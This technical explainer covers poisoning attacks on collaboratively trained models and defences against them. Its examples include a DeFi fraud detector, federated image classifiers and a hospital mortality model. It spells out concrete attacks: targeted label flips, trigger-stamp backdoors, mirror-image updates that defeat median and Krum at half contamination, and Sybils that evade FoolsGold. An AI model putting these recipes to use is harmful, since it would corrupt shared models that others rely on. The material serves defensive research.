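# Defending a shared, continually updated model against poisoned updates

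## What is a shared, continually updated model, and who can poison it?

A shared, continually updated model is a machine-learning model that many people train together over time and that no single organisation owns. Anyone may propose a change, and a public rule determines whether it goes in. People who want the model to fail can therefore try to poison it, which means submitting changes that make its answers worse.

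The idea of a shared, continually updated model borrows from Wikipedia and open-source software. *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris and Waggoner, 2019) objected that companies charge for each prediction and that published models soon go out of date. It proposed a free public model hosted on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and trained through a smart contract, a program that runs publicly on that ledger. An article in Communications of the ACM similarly argued that a broad community should keep improving large pretrained models, using tools such as version control. Collaborative training has since reached a large scale. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a language model of 72 billion parameters with participants who needed nobody's permission to join.

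### The update cycle

Somebody publishes a first model, usually after training it on some trustworthy examples. A participant then submits an update, which is either a labelled training example or a direct change to the model's internal numbers. A merging rule accepts the update, rejects it or blends it with others. The result becomes the new public version, and the next update starts from that version.

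A bad update can do lasting harm because each version builds on the one before. If a harmful update 40 is accepted, updates 41 to 400 all build on a damaged model. Harris and Waggoner point out that a blockchain preserves every earlier version, so users can return to one they trust. But going back to version 39 also discards honest participants' later updates, unless someone reapplies them.

Merging rules differ a good deal. In Harris and Waggoner's design the contract takes one example at a time, stores it and retrains the model on it by a fixed algorithm. In Covenant-72B many participants work at once. Each starts from the same parameters θ(t), trains for 30 steps on its own share of text, and sends a compressed record of the difference between the old parameters and its new ones. The participants average the selected differences into a single Δ(t) and compute

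θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α Δ(t),

where α sets the size of the move. This is close to federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates for a server to combine.

The running example is a fraud detector for decentralised finance, which consists of lending and exchange services that run as smart contracts, with no bank in the middle. Thieves rob these services by sending transactions that exploit flaws in the contracts. Alhaidari, Palanisamy and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *On-Chain Decentralized Learning and Cost-Effective Inference for DeFi Attack Mitigation*, collected 298 such attacks, which cost their victims about $3.74 billion. They built a classifier that labels a transaction as an attack or as normal from seven features, including the sender, the function called and the time. Any platform may train it, one transaction at a time. Their merging rule, Proof-of-Improvement,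 keeps an update only if it raises at least one of four scores on a public set of examples and lowers none.

### What an update changes, and how to score the result

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The simplest version of the fraud detector, logistic regression, has eight parameters: one weight for each of the seven features and one constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and converts the total into a probability p that the transaction is an attack.

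The loss measures how wrong that probability is. For a real attack, a common choice is −ln p, which comes to 0.51 when the model gives a probability of 0.6 and 0.11 when it gives 0.9. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the other way:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ),

with η, the learning rate, setting how far. For logistic regression the arithmetic is short. Each weight changes by η(y − p) times the value of its feature, where the label y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a normal transaction. With p = 0.6, y = 1 and η = 0.1, each weight moves by 0.04 times its feature. Both the label and the feature values enter the step directly, and the participant supplies both.

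Loss is convenient for training, but a platform wants to know how many thefts the detector stops and how many customers it blocks by mistake. A confusion matrix counts both. Suppose the detector examines 500 transactions, of which 100 are attacks:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) |
| 400 normal transactions | 40 (false positives) | 360 (true negatives) |

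Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is (90 + 360) / 500, or 90%. Precision, the share of flagged transactions that are attacks, is 90 / 130, or 69%. Recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, is 90 / 100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 78%. It stays low if either precision or recall is low.

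Accuracy alone can mislead badly when attacks are rare. A detector that never flags anything would score 80% on the same 500 transactions and stop no thefts. One small neural network in Alhaidari and colleagues' tests came close to this, reaching 78% accuracy while catching one attack in eight. By their estimate, it would have let through $1.75 billion of the $1.86 billion at stake in the test data. Two good scores reported together may also come from different models. Their abstract reports detection above 97% and an F1 of 82%, but in the detailed results the network with the 82% F1 has a recall of 93%, and the networks with recall near 98% have an F1 below 80%.

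### Three jobs for trusted data

Accept-or-reject rules need three sets of examples whose labels people have reason to trust. The bootstrap set trains the first version of the model. The rule checks each proposed update against the validation set before deciding whether to accept it. The independent test set is used only to measure how good the model has become.

Alhaidari and colleagues call the examples used by their acceptance rule a "test set", but in the terms above they are a validation set. In their poisoning experiment, they started the model from 50 real transactions drawn at random from both classes. They then used the rule to check every later update on the full test set, and compared filtered with unfiltered training on the same data. Because the rule rejects any update that lowers a score, the filtered model's scores can't fall on the examples used for the check. The model's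 steadiness is therefore partly a result of how the rule works, and only examples not used by the rule could show how much of that steadiness would hold on new transactions.

The role of trusted data can also change. In *DeRelayL* (2026), a scheme for training models in successive rounds on a blockchain, the public test data from one round may become training data in the next. This adds useful training examples, but they can no longer serve as an independent test, since a model can score well on examples it has already learned.

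### What attackers want, know and control

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by these three features and distinguishes two goals relevant to poisoning. An availability attack degrades the model's performance overall, while a targeted attack causes errors only on a few chosen inputs.

For the fraud detector, the first attacker might be a vandal who wants it to block so many honest customers that platforms switch it off. The second might be a thief who needs it to miss one kind of theft. The thief is harder to catch because the four scores may hardly change. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes targeted attacks as preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. Alhaidari and colleagues' threat model includes a participant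 who tries to degrade performance, but they leave hidden backdoors (errors that only a secret trigger sets off) largely to future work. They exclude insiders and stolen signing keys.

Some participants mainly want to be paid. *SENTINEL* (2026) lists people who submit trivial updates or exaggerate their contributions to collect rewards. Others are honest but unhelpful. Harris and Waggoner give the example of a contributor who must label the sentence "The movie is okay" as either happy or sad. A rule based only on an update's effect on the scores doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, but it will reject some honest updates along with the poisoned ones.

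How an attacker can poison the model depends on what the system accepts. If participants submit examples, an attacker can flip labels, such as by marking a real theft as normal, or add feature noise, which distorts the measured values but leaves the label alone. If participants submit parameter changes, an attacker can send a fabricated update, computed from invented data or without any training. Security researchers call the first kind of attack data poisoning and the second model poisoning. *Compression Footprints* explains that model poisoning is stronger because the submitted numbers need not correspond to anything ordinary training would produce.

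It is prudent to assume that the attacker knows nearly everything. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) give their attacker the full defence algorithm and all the clean training data, on the grounds that security should not rest on secrecy. This assumption is nearly true for a public model. The fraud detector's parameters, its rule and its validation set are all stored on a blockchain, so an attacker can run the acceptance check privately and submit only what will pass.

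An attacker may find it harder to see what other participants are sending at the same moment. *PoCQ* (2026) distinguishes blind attackers, who alter their own update without considering anyone else's, from informed ones, who make theirs resemble the normal updates of the round. Blind attacks take little effort but are easy to detect with a statistical test. To mount an informed attack, an attacker must see the whole round's updates, which a decentralised system can try to prevent.

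Estimates of how many participants one attacker can control differ because the systems differ. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) criticises research that assumes attackers can compromise 25% or even 50% of participants, and itself assumes at most 1% for federated learning across large numbers of users' devices. To control a quarter of a network that began with a million honest phones, an attacker would need to add another 333,000, which would cost more than $8 million at about $25 each.

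That argument is much weaker where joining takes only a new account. Steinhardt and colleagues note that creating a user account can be all an attacker needs, and one person can open many such accounts, known as Sybil identities. An attacker can also take over real accounts; *PDLRecover* (2025) allows for both. Some open systems make joining harder. The gatekeeper in *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the internet, can require minimum memory and bandwidth, and checks that a newcomer runs unmodified software. The fraud detector instead requires a deposit with every update, so an attacker's costs grow with the number of submissions, regardless of how many accounts submit them.

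### What "50% malicious" means

The contamination rate is the malicious share of the whole update stream. With h honest updates and m malicious ones, it equals m / (h + m). Many papers report m / h instead, the number of malicious updates relative to honest ones, and the two figures drift apart as attacks grow:

| Malicious updates per 100 honest ones | Contamination rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 23% |
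| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 67% |

Steinhardt and colleagues start with n clean examples and add εn poisoned ones, so their "30% poisoned data" is 23% of what the model trains on. Robust statistics usually follows Peter Huber's convention, which *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) sets out. In that convention, n is the total number of examples and η is the fraction that comes from the adversary, so 30% poisoned data is 30% of the training set.

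*Federated Differential Privacy with Batch Contamination* (2026) applies Huber's rate to whole participants rather than to individual updates, with each participant hostile with a probability below one half. The hostile share of participants equals the hostile share of updates only if everyone submits equally often. If 20% of participants are hostile and each sends five times as many updates as an honest one, they send 56% of all updates.

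The central experiment on the fraud detector has this ambiguity. Alhaidari and colleagues write in the text that they injected malicious updates amounting to 50% of the training data size, but in the caption of the matching figure they refer to 50% adversarial training samples. If there were 600 honest updates, the first wording suggests 300 malicious ones and a contamination rate of one third, while the second suggests 600 and a rate of one half. A method that sides with the majority has an honest majority to follow at one third, but no majority at one half. Read cautiously, the experiment tested a rate somewhere from one third to one half.

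A single contamination rate also doesn't show when the hostile updates arrive. If 300 of 900 updates are hostile, they could be spread evenly, one in every three, or an attacker could send them all right after launch, before any honest updates arrive and when the model has learned only from its bootstrap set. Alhaidari and colleagues observe that this early phase influences how their rule responds to later updates, so two streams with the same contamination rate may leave the model in different states.

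## What do flipped labels and noisy features do to a model?

How far a poisoned update moves a model depends on how confident the model already is. Take a fraud detector with one feature, a weight of 1 and no constant term. A theft arrives with a feature value of 2 and the correct label, 1. The model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, that the transaction is an attack. With a learning rate of 0.1, the training step η(y − p) times the feature comes to

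honest label (y = 1): 0.1 × (1 − 0.88) × 2 = +0.024

flipped label (y = 0): 0.1 × (0 − 0.88) × 2 = −0.176

The flipped example moves the weight about 7.4 times as far as the honest one, in the wrong direction, and it takes seven honest copies of the same example to bring the weight back to 1. The ratio of the flipped step to the honest step is p / (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At p = 0.5 the steps are equally long, and at p = 0.99 the flipped one is 99 times as long. Training corrects a model most strongly where a label contradicts a confident prediction. This is sensible when labels are honest, but it also means that a flipped label has the largest effect on a model that has learned well.

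Neural networks with many classes behave the same way. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) show that the error signal at each output is the predicted probability minus the label. If an attacker labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, training on it pushes the "dog" output down and the "cat" output up, while training on a correctly labeled copy does the reverse.

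### Random flips

One step doesn't determine where the model ends up, because honest examples keep pulling it back. Suppose an attacker flips each label with probability r, whatever the transaction. A transaction that is an attack with probability p can carry the label "attack" for two reasons. Either it is an attack and kept its label, with probability (1 − r)p, or it is normal and the attacker flipped the label, with probability r(1 − p). Adding the two gives

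q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p.

With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model learns q instead of p. The distance from an even guess, q − ½, equals (1 − 2r)(p − ½), so flipping labels shrinks the signal to 1 − 2r times its original size.

| Flip rate r | Signal left | Learned probability when p = 0.9 | Learned probability when p = 0.1 | Examples needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
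| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 20% | 60% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 45% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 100 |
| 50% | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | no number is enough |
| 60% | reversed | 0.42 | 0.58 | no number is enough |

Random flips at a rate below one half therefore make the labels less reliable without changing which answer is most likely. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves a similar result for whole models. At flip rate r, a model with true error rate R disagrees with a share r + (1 − 2r)R of the noisy labels, so the model that makes the fewest real mistakes also disagrees with the fewest labels. However, the number of examples needed to guarantee a good choice grows as 1 / (1 − 2r)², which gives the last column of the table. Cut-offs also need care, because at a flip rate of 20% no learned probability can exceed 0.8,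 and a platform that blocks transactions only above 0.9 would block nothing.

The uncertainty over the contamination rate in Alhaidari and colleagues' experiment therefore matters. If every hostile update had been a random flip, unfiltered training would have kept a third of its signal at a contamination rate of one third, and none of it at a rate of one half.

### Targeted flips

An attacker who flips labels in only one direction needs far fewer updates. Suppose honest participants submit 500 transactions, 100 of them thefts, and an attacker adds 100 copies of those thefts labeled as normal. Half the theft-like examples are now mislabeled, so the detector has no basis for flagging such transactions, even though only 17% of the updates are poisoned. A thief who wants to hide a single method, used in five of the 100 thefts, could outnumber the honest labels with six updates, or about 1.2%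 of the stream, if the model is flexible enough to treat that method separately.

Diochnos gives a general version of this attack. To force an error rate of 10%, the attacker picks a group of inputs that makes up 10% of the data and flips just over half the labels in it, which is just over 5% of all labels. A learner that minimises disagreements then adopts the wrong answer for the whole group, and collecting more data under the same attack doesn't help. The attack is strong because the attacker chooses where to flip. If chance decides which examples the attacker may touch, being able to choose whether to flip each one gives no advantage over flipping them all, because every label the attacker leaves alone stays correct.

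Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested a targeted attack on a small network that identifies vehicles from street recordings. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars (0.5% of the dataset, but about a quarter of the trucks in the training data) made the network classify 95.7% of the trucks in the test data as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme points out that misclassifying every example of a class can lower accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, here 2.7%. But the unchanged accuracy is a little odd, because it should have fallen by about 2.6 points if the unpoisoned network had recognised the trucks. The network may have been poor at recognising trucks from the start, since answering "car" every time would already score 84.4%.

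### Noisy and chosen features

Linear regression, which fits a straight line, shows the effect of feature noise most simply. Let the outcome be y = βx plus an unrelated error, and let participants report x + u instead of x, where u is random noise with an average of zero. The fitted slope is the covariance of the reported input with the outcome, divided by the variance of the reported input. The noise adds nothing to the covariance, because it has no connection to the outcome, but it does add its own variance to the denominator:

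fitted slope = β × signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

If the true slope is 2 and the signal variance is 4, noise with a variance of 1 reduces the fitted slope to 1.6, a variance of 4 reduces it to 1, and a variance of 12 reduces it to 0.5. Statisticians call this effect attenuation. More noise moves the slope closer to zero but never changes its sign.

If only a share c of the updates is noisy, the noise variance in the formula is multiplied by c. Label flips in the same regression, with the classes coded as +1 and −1, multiply the slope by 1 − 2c. The two attacks can then be compared directly, here with noise as variable as the signal itself:

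| Contamination rate | Slope left after random flips | Slope left after feature noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 33% | 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 0% | 67% |

Flips do more damage in this comparison, but noise can be made much larger because a measurement can be wrong by any amount, while a two-class label can be wrong in only one way. If the noise variance is 100 times the signal variance, a contamination rate of 10% leaves only 9% of the slope. The fraud detector could be vulnerable to such large noise because the transaction data that Alhaidari and colleagues list include the amount of currency sent and the price paid for computation, both of which can be enormous.

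A flatter slope doesn't always change the model's decisions. *Attribute noise robust binary classification* (2019) proves that, for a linear classifier trained on squared error, symmetric feature noise at a rate below one half only rescales the classifier, so each input stays on the same side of the boundary. A flatter slope does more harm when one class is rare, because it pulls every prediction towards the average label. Suppose one transaction in five is an attack, so the average is 0.2. If the slope falls to a third of its original value, an attack that scored 0.8 on clean data now scores 0.2 + 0.6/3 = 0.4, and a model with a cut-off of 0.5 misses it.

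Random noise weakens a model without steering it, because errors in one direction tend to offset errors in the other. An attacker can choose errors that all push the same way. For example, suppose 100 accurate points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 2, and their squared inputs add up to 100. The attacker submits one more point with a true input of 3 and a true outcome of 6, but reports the input as −30. The fitted slope drops to (200 − 180) / (100 + 900), or 0.02, and a second such point makes it negative.

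In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov automated the search for damaging features. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. Their attack copies a training example, flips its label, and moves its features in small steps in whichever direction most increases the SVM's loss on a separate sample, retraining the SVM after each step. When the SVM had a straight boundary, the harm kept growing as the point moved further away, so they had to confine the point to a box, and it ended up in a corner. They assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic, but it fits a model trained in public.

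### The limit on learning from a hostile stream

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved in 1993 that even modest contamination can defeat any method that learns only from the stream. In their setting, each example is hostile with probability c, and the attacker chooses the features and label of every hostile example. Once c reaches ε / (1 + ε), no such method can guarantee an error rate below ε. This setting resembles an open update stream, where attackers can add whatever they like but can't alter honest updates.

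Diochnos's version of the proof uses only two kinds of input. Suppose 90% of transactions are transfers, which are known to be normal, and 10% are withdrawals, which are either all attacks or all normal. Among 1,000 honest examples, 100 are correctly labelled withdrawals. The attacker adds 100 withdrawals with the opposite label. Whichever label is correct, the learner sees 100 withdrawals marked as attacks and 100 marked as normal, and more data in the same proportions doesn't break the tie. If the learner guesses wrong, it misclassifies every withdrawal and has an error rate of 10%. The contamination rate is 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%, which is what the formula gives for ε = 0.1.

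Solving the formula for the error shows that no method can guarantee an error rate below c / (1 − c), where c is the contamination rate. This limit is 25% when c is one fifth, and it reaches 50%, no better than tossing a coin, when c is one third.

Randomising the model's answers halves this limit. In the example, a detector that flags withdrawals half the time has an expected error of 5%, whichever label is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that ½ × c / (1 − c) is the best possible error when the model may randomise, and gives a method that comes arbitrarily close to it with a manageable number of examples. The guaranteed error is then 25% at a contamination rate of one third and 50%, the same as tossing a coin, at a rate of one half. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, states Kearns and Li's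 contamination threshold for an error of ε as 2ε / (1 + 2ε), which is Blanc's limit solved for c, and notes that no amount of data or computing time can overcome it.

These limits apply to the worst arrangement of data, and many real streams are easier to learn from. They also assume that the learner has no other reliable evidence. A single trusted label on a withdrawal would break the tie in the example. Accept-or-reject rules get such evidence from a validation set.

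### Measured damage

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues ran an influential early experiment on label flipping, reported in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020). They divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, five participants trained on their own photographs and a server averaged the resulting models. Hostile participants relabelled all their dog photographs as cats and otherwise followed the training procedure.

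| Hostile participants | Fall in recall for dogs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 30% | 50 |
| 40% | 69 |

When 40% of the dog photographs were mislabelled, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the photographs, so only about 4% of all the labels were wrong. Most dogs still had the right label, so a learner that pooled the photographs and followed the majority would have classified them as dogs. Averaging separately trained models gave the attackers more influence than their share of the labels would suggest.

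Tolpegin and colleagues also varied the timing of the attack. When the hostile participants stopped after round 75, the model usually recovered fully by the end. When they started at round 75, the damage depended mainly on who took part in the last few rounds. Final recall for dogs was 57.5% if the last round included at least one hostile participant and 73.1% if it included none. A continually updated model has no final round, so its users are always exposed to the most recent contributors.

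Flipping every class does much more visible damage. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) made 40% of participants swap all their labels in pairs, so that every 0 became a 1, every 1 a 0, and so on. With plain averaging, accuracy was 52% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 47% on CIFAR-10. The best defences they tried reached about 97% and 70%. These figures are averages over all training rounds, including the early ones, when any model does poorly.

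Random flips do less damage, but how much less depends on the type of model. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three kinds of classifier on 8,000 MNIST digits and gave up to 20% of them a random wrong label. At 20%, logistic regression fell from 90.1% to 83.0% accuracy and a linear SVM from 84.0% to 79.1%. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%. The forest was also more robust than the two linear models in a similar test on pictures of clothing, though each result comes from a single random seed.

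Khan and Abusaqer compared label flips with a chosen change to the features, not with random feature noise. They stamped a small white square on 5% of the training digits and relabelled them as 0. All three models then classified at least 98% of stamped test digits as 0, while their accuracy on ordinary digits changed by less than one point. The experiment changes both labels and features, so it can't separate their effects, but it illustrates how a consistent distortion can teach a model something that random noise would not.

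Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained ten types of model to sort malicious software into seven families, flipping between 10% and 100% of the labels. An SVM and a simple neural network barely changed until more than 60% of labels were wrong, while the random forest declined steadily from the start and was the least robust. The 60% result is consistent with the limit of one half, which applies to two classes. With seven, if random flips spread evenly over the six wrong families, the right one remains the most common label until 86% are wrong. The paper is inconsistent about which labels were flipped, describing test labels in its introduction and training labels in its experimental section.

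Older evidence favours trees when the training set is large. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) found that trees and forests kept about 99% accuracy on two datasets with 40% of labels wrong, while SVMs fell to about 90% on one and 80% on the other. Trees need large training sets for this advantage because they sort examples into small groups, and each group needs enough correctly labelled examples to outnumber the flipped ones. Sample size alone doesn't explain the disagreement between the two recent studies, since both used roughly 8,000 examples, though some of the software families had fewer than 75.

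A pretrained network may be another option for data in tables, like the fraud detector's seven features. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that one such network's predictions were only slightly worse after training on noisy labels. Both options would need adapting to a model that learns from one update at a time. A standard random forest has no weights to adjust, so it has to rebuild its trees from stored examples, including any poisoned ones.

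## Why do averages and medians fail when half the updates are hostile?

A system that collects many updates before it changes the model can combine them using a statistic, such as the median, that a few extreme values can't move far. This approach, called robust aggregation, works well while hostile updates are a clear minority. It fails once they make up half of the total, even with a better statistic.

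### Four ways to combine updates

Suppose ten honest participants each propose a change to one weight of the fraud detector. Each trained on different transactions, so their proposals differ: 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The mean is 1.0.

A single attacker can move the mean anywhere. If ten updates average 1, an eleventh of −21 brings the mean to −1, and a more extreme update would move it further. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that an attacker who knows the other updates can do the same to any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights.

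The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, or the average of the two middle values when the number of updates is even. For each parameter, the trimmed mean discards the same fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) defines both rules and requires the share discarded at each end to be below one half, so that some values remain.

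Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. Suppose there are n updates, of which at most f are hostile. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and it keeps the update with the smallest total. If Krum counted the distances to all the updates, two attackers could work together. One would send an extreme update to drag the average away, and the other would submit that displaced average, which would have the smallest total. The proof that Krum works requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so hostile updates must be a minority.

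In the table below, attackers add updates of −1 to the ten honest ones. The trimmed mean discards as many values at each end as there are hostile updates, and Krum sets f to the true number of hostile updates. If that number exceeds a rule's maximum, the rule uses its maximum instead.

| Hostile updates | Contamination rate | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
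| 10 | 50% | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| 12 | 55% | −0.09 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With an honest majority, the median stays within the range of honest values. Nine hostile updates would pull it down only as far as 0.7, the lowest honest proposal. A tenth pushes it outside the honest range, and an eleventh makes it a value the attackers sent. Beyond that point, robust rules do worse than the plain mean, at least against attackers who send moderate values, because the rules discard the honest updates as outliers.

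Even a hostile minority does some damage that more participants can't repair. Yin and colleagues show that when the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, no method can achieve an error smaller than roughly

α/√n + 1/√(nm),

where m participants hold n examples each and a share α of the participants is hostile. With 100 participants, 100 examples each and 20% hostile, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.01. A hundred times as many participants would reduce the second term to 0.001, but the first would stay at 0.02.

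The limit of one half also assumes that honest participants have similar data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that the limit falls to 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the honest participants' gradients spread apart as the average gradient grows. The limit is one half when B² is 0, one third when it is 1, and one quarter when it is 2. In their tests, ten honest participants each held images of only one handwritten digit, and attackers reversed their gradients. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were hostile, even after first blending each update with its neighbours.

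Newer rules are designed to handle varied data. *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) explains that differences between honest updates make hostile ones harder to detect, so its rule rewards updates that lie near others but penalises groups that are suspiciously alike. The rule still requires an honest majority, and was tested with 10% to 30% of participants hostile. The rule in *Compression Footprints* also requires an honest majority, and was tested with nine hostile participants out of 25.

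### Why no statistic can settle a tie

Ten identical updates of −1 would look suspicious, so suppose the attackers copy the honest spread and send −0.7, −0.8, and so on down to −1.3. The server then has 20 numbers in two mirrored clusters. The correct answer is 1 if the positive cluster is honest and −1 if the negative cluster is. The server receives the same 20 numbers in both cases, so any rule that uses only those numbers must return the same answer in both. The two correct answers are 2 apart, so the rule is wrong by at least 1 in one of the cases. Tossing a coin to choose a cluster doesn't help, because the error is then 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1.

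The same argument covers a hostile majority. With 12 hostile updates, ten form the mirror image and the attackers can use the other two however they like. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that when half or more of the participants are hostile, no algorithm can guarantee an error within a fixed multiple of the disagreement among the honest participants. This holds even if attackers can only submit poisoned data, so a system can't escape the limit by refusing direct changes to the parameters.

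With two classes, an attacker can easily build the mirror image of the honest updates by flipping labels. The attacker trains on real examples with the "attack" and "normal" labels exchanged, and sends the updates that honest participants would send if those labels had swapped meanings.

Only information from outside the round can show which half of the updates is honest. As with the disputed withdrawals earlier, one trusted label can be enough. Verified identities help by preventing one attacker from posing as ten participants. A trusted history can also help. If an earlier version of the model is known to have been good, updates that would reverse what it learned are suspect.

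A server that holds trusted data can train on it as an additional honest participant, as in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026). A defence called FLTrust instead compares every update with one computed from a small clean dataset.

### What an honest minority can still teach

When honest data are in the minority, they can still narrow the answer down to a few possibilities. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies list-decodable learning, in which a method returns a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. If a share α of the data is honest, the list needs about 1/α entries, so if one update in four is honest, it needs about four.

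The list stays short because hostile data that resemble the honest data can't shift the answer much, while hostile data that look different form separate clusters. If a fraction α of the data is honest, only about 1/α clusters can be as large as the honest group. In the example with 12 hostile updates of −1, the list would hold two candidates, 1 and −1. Charikar and colleagues show that one candidate is enough for estimating an average when at least 51% of the data is honest.

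The candidates become less accurate as the honest share of the data, α, falls. The error bound for an average is proportional to √(log(2/α)/α) times the spread of the honest data, so it is about 3.3 times as large when 10% of the data is honest as when 50% is.

The defender can then use a small verified sample to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning, and expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from four candidates to 16 would roughly double the number of examples. In some problems a single verified example is enough, because the untrusted data have already narrowed the plausible parameters to a small region. That guarantee allows for some chance of failure, since the one example might be unusual.

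The theory gives less support to the fraud detector. For linear classification, which includes logistic regression, Charikar and colleagues call their own bound "essentially vacuous". It allows a loss of the order of 1/√α, but a model with every weight at zero, which gives each transaction a probability of one half, already has a loss of 0.69. The task may still be possible, but this proof doesn't show how to do it.

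Later work fills part of the gap. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives guarantees for classifiers that apply a single cut-off, such as one that flags every transaction above a certain amount. These guarantees hold even when most of the people supplying labels are hostile, as long as the others are right more often than wrong. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) addresses a different weakness, the inaccurate lists that earlier methods produced. A defender can use trusted examples only to pick the best candidate on the list, so an inaccurate list leads to an inaccurate model.

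### Ten hospitals and their impostors

An attacker who can easily create accounts can turn a minority into a majority. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested how well robust aggregation rules withstand such fake accounts, known as Sybil identities. The study divided 546,028 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one hospital system, among ten simulated hospitals. The hospitals jointly trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital, using seven variables that included age, type of insurance and number of diagnoses. The split was deliberately uneven, and in one version the hospitals' death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%.

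The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the model usually assigns the higher risk to the survivor. Without an attack, the shared model reached 0.869 after 100 rounds, while models that each hospital trained alone averaged 0.852. Sharing therefore helped only slightly, and mostly at hospitals with few deaths.

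In the label-flipping attack, Sybils joined the ten hospitals from round 10 of 50. Each one trained the current model on 5,000 real records with the outcomes reversed, so that patients who died counted as survivors. Tertulino and colleagues configured the trimmed mean and Krum, two alternatives to the median, with the actual number of Sybils, or as close to it as each rule allowed. They also tested norm clipping, which shortens unusually large updates, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble each other over time.

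| Rule | AUC with 5 Sybils (33%) | AUC with 10 Sybils (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Norm clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum performed almost as well with five Sybils as with none, but with ten they fell far below chance. Krum's AUC of 0.113 is very close to the mirrored world of the symmetry argument. Reversing that model's predictions would give an AUC of 0.887, almost the same as Krum achieved with five Sybils, so the model had learned to predict death well but with the labels swapped.

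With ten honest updates and ten hostile ones, the median could have fallen between the two groups, as it did in the one-weight example. Differences between the honest hospitals probably moved it into the hostile group instead. If even one honest value lies on the far side of a tight hostile cluster, both middle values are hostile and the median falls inside the cluster.

FoolsGold survived the tie without contradicting the symmetry argument because it also assumes that attackers resemble each other more than honest participants do. Tertulino and colleagues broke this assumption with Sybils that each sent a shared random vector plus separate random noise. The Sybils then resembled each other less than the hospitals did, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. Five Sybils held about a third of the total weight at round 10 and all of it by round 26, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

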